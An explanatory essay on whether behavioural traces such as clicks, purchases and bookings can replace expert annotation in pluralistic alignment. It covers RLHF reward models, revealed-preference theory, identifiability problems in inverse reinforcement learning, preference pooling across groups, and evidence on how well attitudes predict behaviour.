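# Inferring human values from behavioural data instead of expert annotation for pluralistic alignment

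## What annotation supplies and what behaviour might supply instead

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to make an AI system reflect or serve the differing values of many people, instead of fitting it to one average or majority view. To do this for a language model, developers need evidence about what different people value, and they mostly get it by asking. They pay people to compare the model's replies or to write and check examples, and they reuse answers that people gave to pollsters. All of this is annotation, meaning labels, ratings or texts that people produce on request and developers use to train or test a model.

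The alternative is to use records of what people do anyway. A behavioural trace is a record of something a person did for their own reasons, such as a click, a purchase, a follow or a move in a game, rather than to report an opinion. Websites and apps routinely collect these traces, but the traces have no labels, so someone has to infer the value from the act, and this inference is most of the difficulty.

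### How human ratings train a language model

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a huge body of text, so at that stage it continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The raw model produces George W. Bush's name, then continues with governors, senators and stray web text. A model with further training gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

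That further training is called fine-tuning, and it uses a smaller, carefully chosen set of data. In the standard recipe, developers first train the model on questions paired with good answers. They then show people two or more of the model's replies to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they use the reward model to score new replies from the language model and adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Using people's choices in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

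The usual reward model gives each reply a single score $r$ and assumes that the chance of a person preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between the scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer A and 40 prefer B. The best-fitting reward gap is ln(60/40), about 0.41, and training then pushes the model towards A for everybody, including the 40 who preferred B. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that fitting an average preference treats the variation between people as noise when it is information.

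AI models now do much of the writing and judging. According to Lambert, answers from stronger models have largely replaced human-written ones in the first step, but the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### Annotation in three examples

Ratings of replies are the kind of annotation used directly in alignment training. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports 233,319 comparisons collected from annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. It gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, and a rater's choice between the two is evidence about that difference. But the rater has to see both replies. When the researchers sampled four replies to everyday prompts in the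 ordinary way, only 15% of the sets, averaged across models, included a reply that leaned towards traditional values. Prompting a model to write four replies at once "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. Without a step like this, hiring more raters does not help much, because they cannot choose a reply that no model offered.

Other annotation depends on knowing a culture from the inside. For *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025), native speakers gathered and wrote 3,490 questions, mostly about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, on topics such as social norms, proverbs and what locals take for granted. Nine language models answered each question, and the annotators scored the answers from 1 to 10 for how well they fitted the expectations of people from that culture. The best and worst answers to each question then became a training pair. Models trained on this set improved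 more than models trained on generic preference data three to seventeen times as large. *CARE* had two main annotators for Chinese culture, two for Arab and five for Japanese. Further annotators scored a sample and agreed closely with them, but agreement among so few people is weak evidence that they represent hundreds of millions. Some projects recruit more widely, such as *CuBEs* (2026), which had at least five annotators from each of 12 cultures judge how models behaved in conversations.

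Opinion surveys can serve as annotation even though pollsters did not write them for language models. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, to compare models' answers with those of 60 American demographic groups. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) used surveys to train models. One survey question is how likely a woman is to lose a job or promotion to a man who is no better qualified, with options from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The model is given the question and a group, such as people who live in the American South, and is trained to predict the share of that group that chose each option. Training on 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs of a group and its answers reduced the gap between the model's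 predictions and the human answers by up to 46% compared with the best earlier methods.

### The complaints against it

The obvious complaint about annotation is its cost. Lambert estimates that a serious collection of preference data costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. In *CultureSynth* (2025), native speakers' work on each culture question and its answer cost roughly $0.57 to $1.71. Cultural annotation also requires new people with the right background for every culture a developer wants to add. Annotators often come from a narrow group, too. Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues, who trained models on advertising audiences instead in *ALPHA* (2026), complain that models pick up the values of annotators who are mostly young, liberal, well educated and not religious.

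Annotations can also become less accurate with age. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session included 60 pairs of patients, six of which were repeated in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair 6–20% of the time, and more often when the case involved harder trade-offs. Models trained on the least consistent participants' answers had error rates 5–16% higher than those trained on the most consistent participants' answers, and these errors grew over time.

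Two weeks is too short to show anyone's values changing with the times, and Keswani and colleagues think some of the inconsistency comes from fatigue or inattention. Behavioural traces would presumably be inconsistent too, since they are also choices. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) offers some evidence over a longer period by comparing models with successive waves of opinion surveys. The models matched the latest wave best, possibly because their human feedback came from recent annotators. If so, a model reflects the opinions of the years in which people rated it, and somebody has to pay for new ratings as opinions change, whereas new traces accumulate as people go about their lives.

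### What a pluralistic model would do

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "reflecting many people's values". *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the difference with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

- **Overton pluralism**, after the political term for the range of views that the public finds acceptable. The model sets out all the reasonable answers: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, keep the current access. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it.
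- **Steerable pluralism.** The model answers faithfully from whichever perspective the user specifies, for example one that puts access for people with limited mobility first.
- **Distributional pluralism.** The model gives each answer as often as a particular population does. If residents split 50%, 30% and 20% over the three options, so do the model's answers.

All three kinds of pluralism have known problems. Overton pluralism requires somebody to decide which views are reasonable, and a careless choice gives fringe claims false balance. Steerable pluralism can lead to stereotyping when models are steered by group. Under distributional pluralism, a model that matches a population will repeat a harmful view as often as people hold it. The three also need different data. Distributional pluralism needs frequencies, which behavioural traces supply in bulk, at least for actions. It is much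 less clear how a count of clicks could establish that a view is reasonable, as Overton pluralism requires.

It also matters whether the frequencies describe the whole population or each group within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, with 80% of one and 20% of the other favouring an option. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still matches the overall rate of 50%.

Much of the evidence on these questions comes in two measures that Santurkar and colleagues introduced. Representativeness is how closely a model's distribution of answers matches that of a population. For a question with $N$ ordered options the score is

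$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where $W$, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps along the scale by which one would have to shift the model's answers to turn them into the human ones. If everybody answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always answers "a fair amount", one step away, scores 0.67, and a model that always answers "not at all" scores 0. The final figure is an average over all questions. Steerability is how well a model's answers match those of a particular group after an instruction to answer as one of its members.

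### Saying and doing

Suppose a woman who flies twice a month says she cares about the environment. When a pollster asks whether the government should tax jet fuel, she says yes. Her answer is an opinion, a view on a particular issue. It may express an attitude, a lasting favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, in her case disapproval of air travel. The attitude may in turn rest on a value, a broad standard by which she judges many things. Protecting nature is one such value, and it would also bear on what she eats and how she votes.

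If a traveller tells an interviewer that she would rather go by train, that is a stated preference. Her revealed preference is what an observer infers she wants from what she chooses. If she books flights, her bookings suggest that she prefers to fly. The idea of revealed preference comes from economics and assumes that what consumers do can reveal what they prefer. *Understanding Attitudes towards Proenvironmental Travel* (Fang, Xu and Chen, 2014) applies it to journeys in the Chinese city of Tangshan.

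The observer may be wrong about her. Perhaps her employer books the flights, her parents live overseas, or there is no train. Such circumstances also affect how much whole populations fly. *Give Up Flights?*, a study of people's willingness to fly less, cites earlier research in which income and education both predicted how much people had flown. So a record of flights partly reflects who can afford them and whose work requires them.

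Behaviour also may not show whether a person endorses a choice, meaning that she approves of it on reflection. A person may book a cheap weekend flight, enjoy it, and still wish she were the kind of person who wouldn't have. A model that learned from her bookings would serve her differently from one that learned from her answers to questions about her values, and she might not want the model based on her bookings.

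### How little one trace holds

Researchers use many kinds of behavioural traces. Platforms record engagement (clicks, likes, shares, comments and watch time). Other traces include purchases, journeys, lists of whom a person follows, and moves in games. For chat products, Lambert mentions the time someone spends on a page, closing a tab, and repeating a question that the model presumably answered badly the first time. Some traces are tied to one account, while others reach researchers only as figures for a group, such as the share of an advertisement's audience that was female and under 25.

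Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe the signals about opinions in their data as "sparse", which covers two separate problems. One is that most people leave little evidence of their views on any particular issue. The woman above may take 24 trips a year but never click on anything to do with fuel taxes. Researchers can partly get round this by pooling data from many people, but they then learn about the group and not about her.

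Each trace also carries little information about any given opinion, and pooling helps less here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 in every 1,000 supporters of a jet-fuel tax click on an advertisement for rail holidays, compared with 10 in every 1,000 opponents. An observer who starts at even odds and sees someone click should be only about 55% confident that this person supports the tax. Ten such clicks would raise that to 86% if they were independent, but they rarely are, because someone who likes trains will click all ten times. Over a million people the difference would be unmistakable, which is why traces look more promising for groups than for individuals. Even then, the observer could not tell from the count alone whether the difference comes from views about tax or from, say, living near a station.

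Annotation also provides limited data. Lambert calls preference data "sparse in count" for the complexity of what it has to represent. But a survey answer at least bears directly on the question asked.

### A scale, not two boxes

Annotation and behaviour are better thought of as two ends of a scale, since rating a reply is itself something a person does. ChatGPT has shown ordinary users two replies and let them pick one. Lambert describes how the makers of image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures and fine-tune their models on the one the user selects. That selection serves as a label for training, although the user made it to get a picture and was not trying to inform anybody.

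| Record | What the person is trying to do | Who sets the options |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answer | Report an opinion | Pollster |
| Paid comparison of two replies | Judge as instructed, for a wage | Developer and model |
| Thumbs-up in a chat product | Give feedback, or show thanks or annoyance | Model |
| Choice of one picture from four | Get a good picture | Model |
| Minutes spent on a video | Be entertained or informed | Platform |
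| Flight booking | Get somewhere | Airlines, income, geography |

Further down the table, people think less about how their answer looks and more about what they want at that moment. They are somewhat less tempted to give a respectable answer, but there are more possible explanations for what they do. As Wu and Bodhwani warn, "engagement is not necessarily endorsement". The limit on options applies to every row. A rater can only pick among the replies a model wrote, and a viewer among the videos a platform put forward.

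Bhattacharyya and colleagues ask whether training on actions can match training on expert-annotated data, and they suggest on their project page that behaviour could "replace or complement" such annotation. To complement annotation, behavioural data would only have to add something that the available ratings and surveys lack, such as fresher data or data from groups that annotators rarely come from. Replacing annotation would be much harder, because behavioural data would have to contain enough information about people's values on their own, including on matters where nobody buys or clicks anything. Someone would also still have to check the result, which so far has meant comparing it with what people say in polls.

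## What actions can reveal in principle

With enough bookings, an observer could measure precisely how often a woman flies. But the bookings might look the same whether she enjoys flying or wrongly believes that the train takes all day, and more bookings would not help. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether any amount of data could single out one of the rival explanations. For behaviour to replace annotation, people's values would have to be at least roughly identifiable from what they do. Economists have worked on a version of this question since the 1930s by studying shoppers' choices.

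### Consistent and inconsistent shoppers

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed describing consumers by what they buy, so that economists would not have to rely on an unobservable quantity of satisfaction. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have bought another for less, she reveals that she prefers the first.

A shopper's purchases can be inconsistent with each other. Suppose tea costs $1 a packet and coffee $2. A shopper spends $10 on two packets of tea and four of coffee, although four of tea and two of coffee would have cost only $8. A week later the prices have swapped, and she spends $10 on four of tea and two of coffee, although her first basket would have cost $8. Her first purchase suggests that she prefers the first basket, and her second suggests the opposite. If she always likes having more, no utility function (a rule that gives each basket a number,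 higher for baskets she likes better) can fit both purchases.

Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, survey the conditions that rule out such contradictions. The main one is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which covers chains of any length. If a shopper's choices reveal that she likes basket 1 at least as much as basket 2, basket 2 at least as much as basket 3, and so on down to the last, then she must never buy the last basket when the first was strictly cheaper. Any shopper who maximises an increasing utility function obeys this rule. Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967: if a set of purchases obeys the rule, some well-behaved utility function explains all of them. To check, one looks for a utility $u^t$ for the basket bought in each week $t$, and a positive number $\lambda^t$ for the worth of an extra dollar that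 week, such that for every pair of weeks

$$u^s \le u^t + \lambda^t \, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t)$$

The last term is how much more week $s$'s basket $x^s$ would have cost than week $t$'s basket $x^t$ at week $t$'s prices $p^t$. A computer can solve this quickly. Hal Varian developed the test further and named the axiom in 1982.

Passing the test usually doesn't identify a single utility function, because many different sets of numbers satisfy the inequalities. A shopper will also pass whatever she buys if her budget grows so fast that she could never have afforded her later baskets earlier. The test also assumes that she likes having more. Without that assumption, a constant utility function, under which she is indifferent between everything, fits any purchases. The assumption is reasonable for groceries but much harder to defend for news articles or videos, where people mostly spend time rather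 than money and more is often worse.

### Duty, habit and belief

People sometimes choose inconsistently for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Erna, a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in the bowl and takes nothing. If there had been an orange as well, she would have taken the apple. Her choices violate a standard consistency condition, under which removing an orange she wouldn't have chosen should not change what she chooses.

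An economist can make the choices consistent by redescribing the options, since "the last apple" is different from "an apple". But if the observer can redescribe options freely, any behaviour can be made consistent and the test rules out nothing. To choose the right description, the observer must already know that Erna cares about manners, which is the kind of thing he was trying to find out.

The economist Amartya Sen made a more general objection in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools". He complained that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to describe her choices, interests, welfare and idea of what should be done. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" he asked (passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). Erna's choice follows her sense of duty and goes against her appetite. Other choices follow habit, as many food choices do, or a mistaken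 belief, like the flyer's belief about the train.

This is a practical as well as a philosophical problem for pluralistic alignment. Building a model that reflects what people think is right requires knowing what they believe should be done, while building one that makes them better off requires knowing what improves their welfare. A single ordering inferred from their choices and used for both purposes may be wrong for either.

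### A chooser who makes mistakes

A single careless purchase can fail Afriat's test. Machine learning researchers therefore usually assume that people choose well on average and make random errors. They use the formula behind RLHF's reward models, with the utilities $U_A$ and $U_B$ in place of the replies' scores and a new factor $b$ for the person's reliability, which the reward models fix at 1:

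$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(U_A - U_B)}}$$

At $b = 0$ a person chooses between two options at random, and as $b$ grows she picks the better one more consistently. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning and alignment.

A shopper who never errs reveals only the order of her preferences, because any set of numbers in the same order fits her choices equally well. If she sometimes errs, an observer can also learn something about how strong her preferences are, because people confuse two options more often when they value them almost equally.

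The trouble is that $b$ and the utilities enter the formula only as a product. Suppose the woman picks the plane over the train 73% of the time. Since ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1, the observer learns that $b$ times the utility gap is about 1, and all of these fit:

| Reliability $b$ | Utility of plane minus train | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | She likes the plane better and often errs |
| 2 | 0.5 | She likes it only half as much better and errs less |
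| −1 | −1 | She likes the train better and tends to pick what she likes less |

The difference between the first two rows hardly matters when the observer cares about one person making one kind of choice, because doubling or halving all her utilities leaves their order unchanged. It matters much more when comparing people. If two travellers both choose the plane 73% of the time, one may care twice as much as the other but choose half as reliably. A model that weighs one person's interests against another's would need to account for this difference, which can't be recovered from the choice rates.

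The observer rejects the third row because he assumes that people mostly pursue what they want, and so don't book flights in order to be unhappy. He brought that assumption with him and did not learn it from the bookings.

### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

Most behaviour of interest consists of many linked choices. A traveller leaves home, reaches the airport, waits and boards, and most of these steps make sense only because of where they lead. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), extends revealed preference to such sequences.

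The researcher writes down the situations a person can be in (states), what she can do in each (actions), and how likely each action is to lead to each next state. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores each step, and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. The inverse problem starts from the behaviour, called a policy, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The method suits games well because the researcher knows every state and legal move, and researchers have applied it to a cooking game.

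Ng and Russell identified all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. These always include a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy equally good. Their algorithms therefore need a way to choose among the functions, such as preferring one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible rule, but nothing in the person's behaviour shows that the reward function it selects is the true one.

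### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that choosing the simplest theory does not work for inferring human goals.

One model splits a person into two parts: a reward function $R$, which is what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her biases, habits and errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $p(R)$. Even if he knows that policy perfectly, any reward function can fit it, because some planner would always turn that reward function into the observed behaviour. So without assumptions about the planner, he learns nothing about what she wants.

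Preferring simplicity ought to help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. But three absurd explanations are barely more complex than the policy:

- She wants nothing, and her planner outputs this policy regardless.
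- She is perfectly rational, and what she wants is to do exactly what she does at each moment.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and always picks the worst option by her own standards.

A reasonable explanation has to include more detail, such as how strongly irrelevant numbers influence what she will pay and why this bias is apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. This makes it longer than the absurd explanations, so a preference for brevity tends to count against it. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner in any reasonable explanation also gives another that is almost exactly as simple and fits every observation, but has the opposite goals. This is the same reversal as in the third row of the table, applied to a whole life's behaviour.

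The sign reversal and the low complexity of the absurd explanations can be proved from the definitions, provided the programming language has no strange built-in shortcuts. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that reasonable explanations are much more complex, and they support this with examples. Even without the conjecture, the sign reversal is enough to show that simplicity can't pick out the correct explanation.

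Few people will worry that their neighbours secretly want the opposite of everything they pursue, but more ordinary cases are harder to resolve. Someone who says she wants to fly less but keeps flying may be weak-willed, or she may not have meant what she said. Her bookings are consistent with both explanations, although the first attributes the discrepancy to her planner (the process that turns her goals into actions) and the second to the goals themselves.

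People make such judgements about each other all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans must share assumptions about what counts as reasonable, which they call normative assumptions, and that a machine would need these too. But these assumptions vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A developer who builds one culture's assumptions into a machine could therefore set it up to misread another culture's values before collecting any data from that culture.

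### When the model of the chooser is slightly wrong

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows how much ambiguity remains when an observer accepts the noisy-choice model with a positive $b$, and what happens when the model is slightly wrong.

If people choose as the model assumes, then with unlimited data the inferred reward function will rank every possible policy in the same order as the true one, as long as the environment is the one in which the observer learned it. The remaining ambiguity about the reward function doesn't affect the ranking in that environment.

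Ambiguity about what people value can do harm when the environment changes. Imagine two travellers at an airport where one flight in ten is late. The first gives an on-time arrival a value of 10 and a late one 0, so the flight is worth 9 on average. The second doesn't mind delays and values the flight at 9 either way. Both value the train at 7, so the gap is 2 for both and they will choose the plane equally often. Nobody could tell the two apart from their choices at this airport. At an airport where half the flights are late, the flight is worth only 5 to the first traveller, so she should take the train, while the second should still fly. Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models always leave ambiguity of this kind, and that it rules out any guarantee once the environment differs at all from the original.

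Learning from clicks to rank the same feed is roughly the first situation, at least until the feed changes. Using clicks to decide how a chatbot should talk about abortion or taxes is the second situation, which is the one that matters for replacing annotation.

Some errors in the model matter more than others. If the observer assumes the wrong value of $b$, the inferred order of policies is still correct as long as the true $b$ is positive. If the observer needs to know only the person's best policy, the noisy-choice model also works for anyone who picks the best action most often and every other action sometimes. Models that assume perfect choice are not robust to any error.

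Errors about patience are more serious. Suppose a language course is worth 10 to someone but the benefit comes a year later, while an evening of videos is worth 6 now. If she discounts benefits a year away by half, the course is worth 5 to her today, so she watches the videos. An observer who assumes she discounts them by only 10% will mistake her impatience for a lack of interest in languages and conclude that the course's benefit is worth less than 6.7 to her.

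That is a large error about patience, but Skalse and Abate show that even an arbitrarily small one can be enough. A reward function might give a traveller 950 points for reaching the airport and take away 1,000 when she leaves it a step later. If each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.95, the loss counts as 950 on arrival, so the two cancel and don't affect what she does. Someone who applies the same reward function with a factor of 0.94 counts the loss as 940. Each visit to the airport then brings a net gain of 10 points, perhaps more than the trip is worth. There is no limit on the size of the cancelling amounts, so even a tiny error in the factor can leave a gain large enough to change behaviour.

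These are worst cases, and few sensible algorithms would settle on such a strange reward function. Skalse and Abate prove that inferences can fail, not that they usually do, and they cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which more accurate models of the chooser gave more accurate rewards. Still, nobody knows a real user's discount factor to within 1%. The standard models also all assume that people discount at a constant rate, but some evidence suggests that people weigh the near future especially heavily.

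The observer can also be wrong about which options a person had. According to Skalse and Abate, earlier work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan found that this mistake can sometimes be catastrophic for the inference. An observer can easily make it when using viewing records that omit which videos the platform suggested.

### What would narrow the possibilities

One reply is to make better assumptions about irrationality. Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), distinguishes two approaches. Researchers can write known biases into the model by hand, as Evans and colleagues did for people who discount the near future too steeply, or they can try to learn the biases from data. The first approach works only for biases that have already been discovered and measured. The second requires either some tasks where the person's goals are known or an initial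 assumption that she is nearly rational, and researchers who tried it reported serious practical difficulties.

Information about beliefs also helps. If the observer knows that the woman thinks the train takes nine hours when it takes five, he can stop treating her flight bookings as evidence that she dislikes trains. But booking another flight won't reveal this belief, so someone has to ask her or check what she has looked up.

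Observing people in varied circumstances is probably the best way to resolve this ambiguity from behaviour alone. The two travellers who looked identical at a punctual airport would behave differently at an unpunctual one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Amin and Singh that, for a person who always chooses optimally, observing her in a sufficiently rich class of environments resolves this kind of ambiguity. Companies constantly vary prices, layouts and recommendations, so they may be well placed to make such observations. But varying the environment cannot resolve the sign reversal, because a person with opposite goals and an opposite planner would behave identically in every environment.

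The last remedy is to use what people say. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes that a demonstration, a correction, a comparison and even switching a robot off can all count as choices from a set of options, and that the noisy-choice formula links each of them to the same reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that researchers have also extended the formula to stated preferences and ordinary speech. Statements and actions then both provide evidence about the same reward function.

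Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that the woman wants to fly and that she wants to take the train but flies out of habit. If both explanations predict the same bookings, his estimate will stay at 50% however many bookings he sees. Suppose she then says that she would rather take the train. If 80% of habitual flyers would say this and only 20% of people who like flying would, he should be 80% confident that she flies out of habit. If instead half of the people who like flying would say it, because it sounds responsible, he should be only about 62% confident.

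Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also covers speech, since speaking is a form of behaviour. A person could in theory mean the opposite of everything she says, so the observer still has to assume that people are more likely to say something when it is true. This assumption is fairly modest, and people often make different errors in speech than in action. Asking people questions is therefore one of the most effective ways to reduce the ambiguity of behaviour, but it is a form of annotation.

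### Opposed groups that look indifferent

So far there has been one person to explain. Pluralism makes the problem harder because most datasets mix people who want different things.

Suppose members of one group choose reply A over reply B 88% of the time, and members of a second group of equal size do so 12% of the time. With $b = 1$, the utility gaps are about +2 and −2, so both groups have strong preferences. Together they choose A 50% of the time, and fitting a single utility function to the pooled data gives a gap of zero. The result would be the same if nobody preferred either reply.

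The consequences are worse when there is a third option. Say the first group values A at 2 and B at 0, the second values them the other way round, and both value a bland reply C at 1.2. In pooled comparisons C beats both A and B about 54% of the time, so the fitted model ranks C first and everybody receives it. C is a defensible compromise if everyone must receive the same reply, but a chatbot can give different people different replies, and each group would prefer its own favourite.

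Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but does not appear in the data, such as who is choosing. They proved that when there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility. Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 2 units of utility and 40% prefer B by 5. Average utility favours B by 0.8, but the majority choose A 88% of the time and the minority choose B over 99% of the time, so A wins 53% of pooled comparisons. The minority's preference is far stronger, but this has a limited effect on the comparisons because they cannot choose B more than 100% of the time.

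Recording who made each choice solves much of this. An observer who sees each person choose twice can detect the division without knowing anything about the groups. If everyone were indifferent, half of them would make the same choice both times. In the divided population, where one group picks an option 88% of the time and the other 12%, about 79% would. An observer with only one choice per person, or only a total for the whole audience, cannot tell the two cases apart, however many people there are. Behavioural data tied to an account therefore has an advantage over many annotation projects, because a platform may observe the same person hundreds of times, while those projects collect only a few judgements from each rater. Figures for an advertisement's audience don't link choices to individuals, and breaking them down by age or sex helps only if people within each category agree.

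### One person's several priorities

The same pooling can happen inside one person. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study people who judge an automated decision rule by several priorities at once. In their running example, a trolley will hit one of two groups of people, and the rule must decide whom to spare. Someone may want the rule to save as many people as possible and also to save members of her family. If one group contains 1,000 strangers and the other her mother, these priorities conflict, and she may have no answer she would stand by. If the choice is between an old sandwich and a plastic bag, she has no answer because she doesn't care. Forced to choose, she might pick each option half the time in both cases.

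Flanigan and Si prove that standard models of comparisons, including the one behind RLHF, are special cases of their model in which the difference between conflict and indifference disappears. These standard models combine all of a person's priorities into one score for each option and treat indecision as random noise. The loss is especially serious for values, because indecision about moral questions often looks like conflict. Treating that conflict as indifference would let any trivial advantage decide the choice.

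Their second result concerns priorities that can only be judged across many cases, as is true of many ideas of fairness. For example, someone may want the rule to avoid harming one group disproportionately. Whether it should spare a particular person then depends on whom it spares in other cases, which a single comparison leaves out. Flanigan and Si show that some priorities of this kind can't be detected from the comparisons at all, even by a researcher who suspects that they exist.

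Clicks and purchases seem to share both limits of the survey questions that Flanigan and Si studied. They are choices between particular options, and a purchase record doesn't show whether the buyer was torn. A survey can at least let people say they are undecided, and in Flanigan and Si's simulations, this considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn people's preferences accurately.

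### Whether preferences are enough

Even a perfect record of someone's preferences might leave out part of her values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, using concepts such as kindness or dignity, and that these concepts are lost when preferences are reduced to a utility number. They also argue that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale, so a person may have no fixed rate for trading friendship against money until she has to choose between them. They would rather align an AI system with standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and they think the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

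This objection also applies to annotation that consists of picking one reply over another. It applies less to written explanations or survey questions about principles.

A defender of preferences can accept most of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' critique and still reply that choices only need to be evidence of values. Researchers do not have to summarise behaviour in one number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest alternatives, including models that score options on several dimensions or leave some pairs unranked, and behavioural data could help to fit such models. They also accept learning a reward function for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values against each other. If two people would make the same choices in every possible situation, including what they would say and which rules they would vote for, it is hard to see what an AI system should do differently for them.

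That is a strong reply, but it relies on choices in every possible situation, and nobody has records of those. Suppose one person avoids beef for religious reasons and another because of its effect on the climate. Their shopping is identical until a shop starts selling low-emission beef grown in a laboratory, which the second may buy and the first probably won't. Records from before then would not distinguish them. Asking each why they avoid beef probably would, if they know their own reasons and will share them.

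## How closely actions follow attitudes and values

Choices are good evidence of values only if people tend to act on what they think. Psychologists have tested this since the 1930s by asking people about their attitudes and then recording what they do. Their results also apply to inferring attitudes from actions, because a correlation is the same in both directions. For example, if people's attitudes to air travel only weakly predict whether they will book a flight, then a booking is only weak evidence of a person's attitude.

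### Early failures

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time when prejudice against Asians was common. Only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited turned them away. Six months later he wrote to the same businesses asking whether they would accept Chinese guests, and 118 of the 128 that replied said no.

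LaPiere's 1934 study became the standard example of people saying one thing and doing another, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. In a handbook chapter, *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues report the objection that the person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that readers have misunderstood LaPiere, and that he was warning that questionnaires can fail to measure how people tend to act.

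That reading favours behavioural data, but the behaviour was misleading too. LaPiere was with the couple, and a receptionist who disliked Chinese people might still have given them a room to avoid an argument. Anyone with only the guest registers would have concluded that American hoteliers of the 1930s had no objection to Chinese guests.

Other early studies that compared the attitudes and actions of the same people also found little connection. In 1937 Stephen Corey let students mark their own tests and found virtually no correlation between their attitude to cheating and how much they cheated. Allan Wicker reviewed the literature in 1969 and concluded that correlations between attitudes and actions are "rarely above .30, and often are near zero", and he doubted that people have stable attitudes.

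If measures of attitude and behaviour both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.30, someone whose attitude is more favourable than most people's has about a 60% chance of doing the relevant thing more than most people do. With no correlation, the chance would be 50%.

### What later reviews found

Later researchers combined the results of many studies statistically. Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, covered 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and behaviour. Wallace, Paulson and colleagues (2005), in *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?*, covered 797 studies. They estimated a correlation of 0.41 when social pressure and the difficulty of the behaviour were average, and a weaker one when either was greater.

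*Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (Glasman and Albarracín, 2006) reports the highest of these averages, 0.51. It combined 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 participants, but included only attitudes that people had just formed about something unfamiliar, such as a new kind of puzzle or a proposed university exam. Almost all the experiments were laboratory studies of students, and the researchers recorded the behaviour within about two weeks, often immediately. Even so, the correlations in individual conditions ranged from −0.24 to 0.81.

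Some reviewers also correct for measurement error, to estimate how strong the relationship would be if the measures were perfect. Kim and Hunter's correction in 1993 raised their average from 0.47 to 0.79, while Eckes and Six's in 1994 raised theirs only from 0.39 to 0.49. These corrections help show whether attitudes matter, but anyone who infers attitudes from real clicks has to work with imperfect measures.

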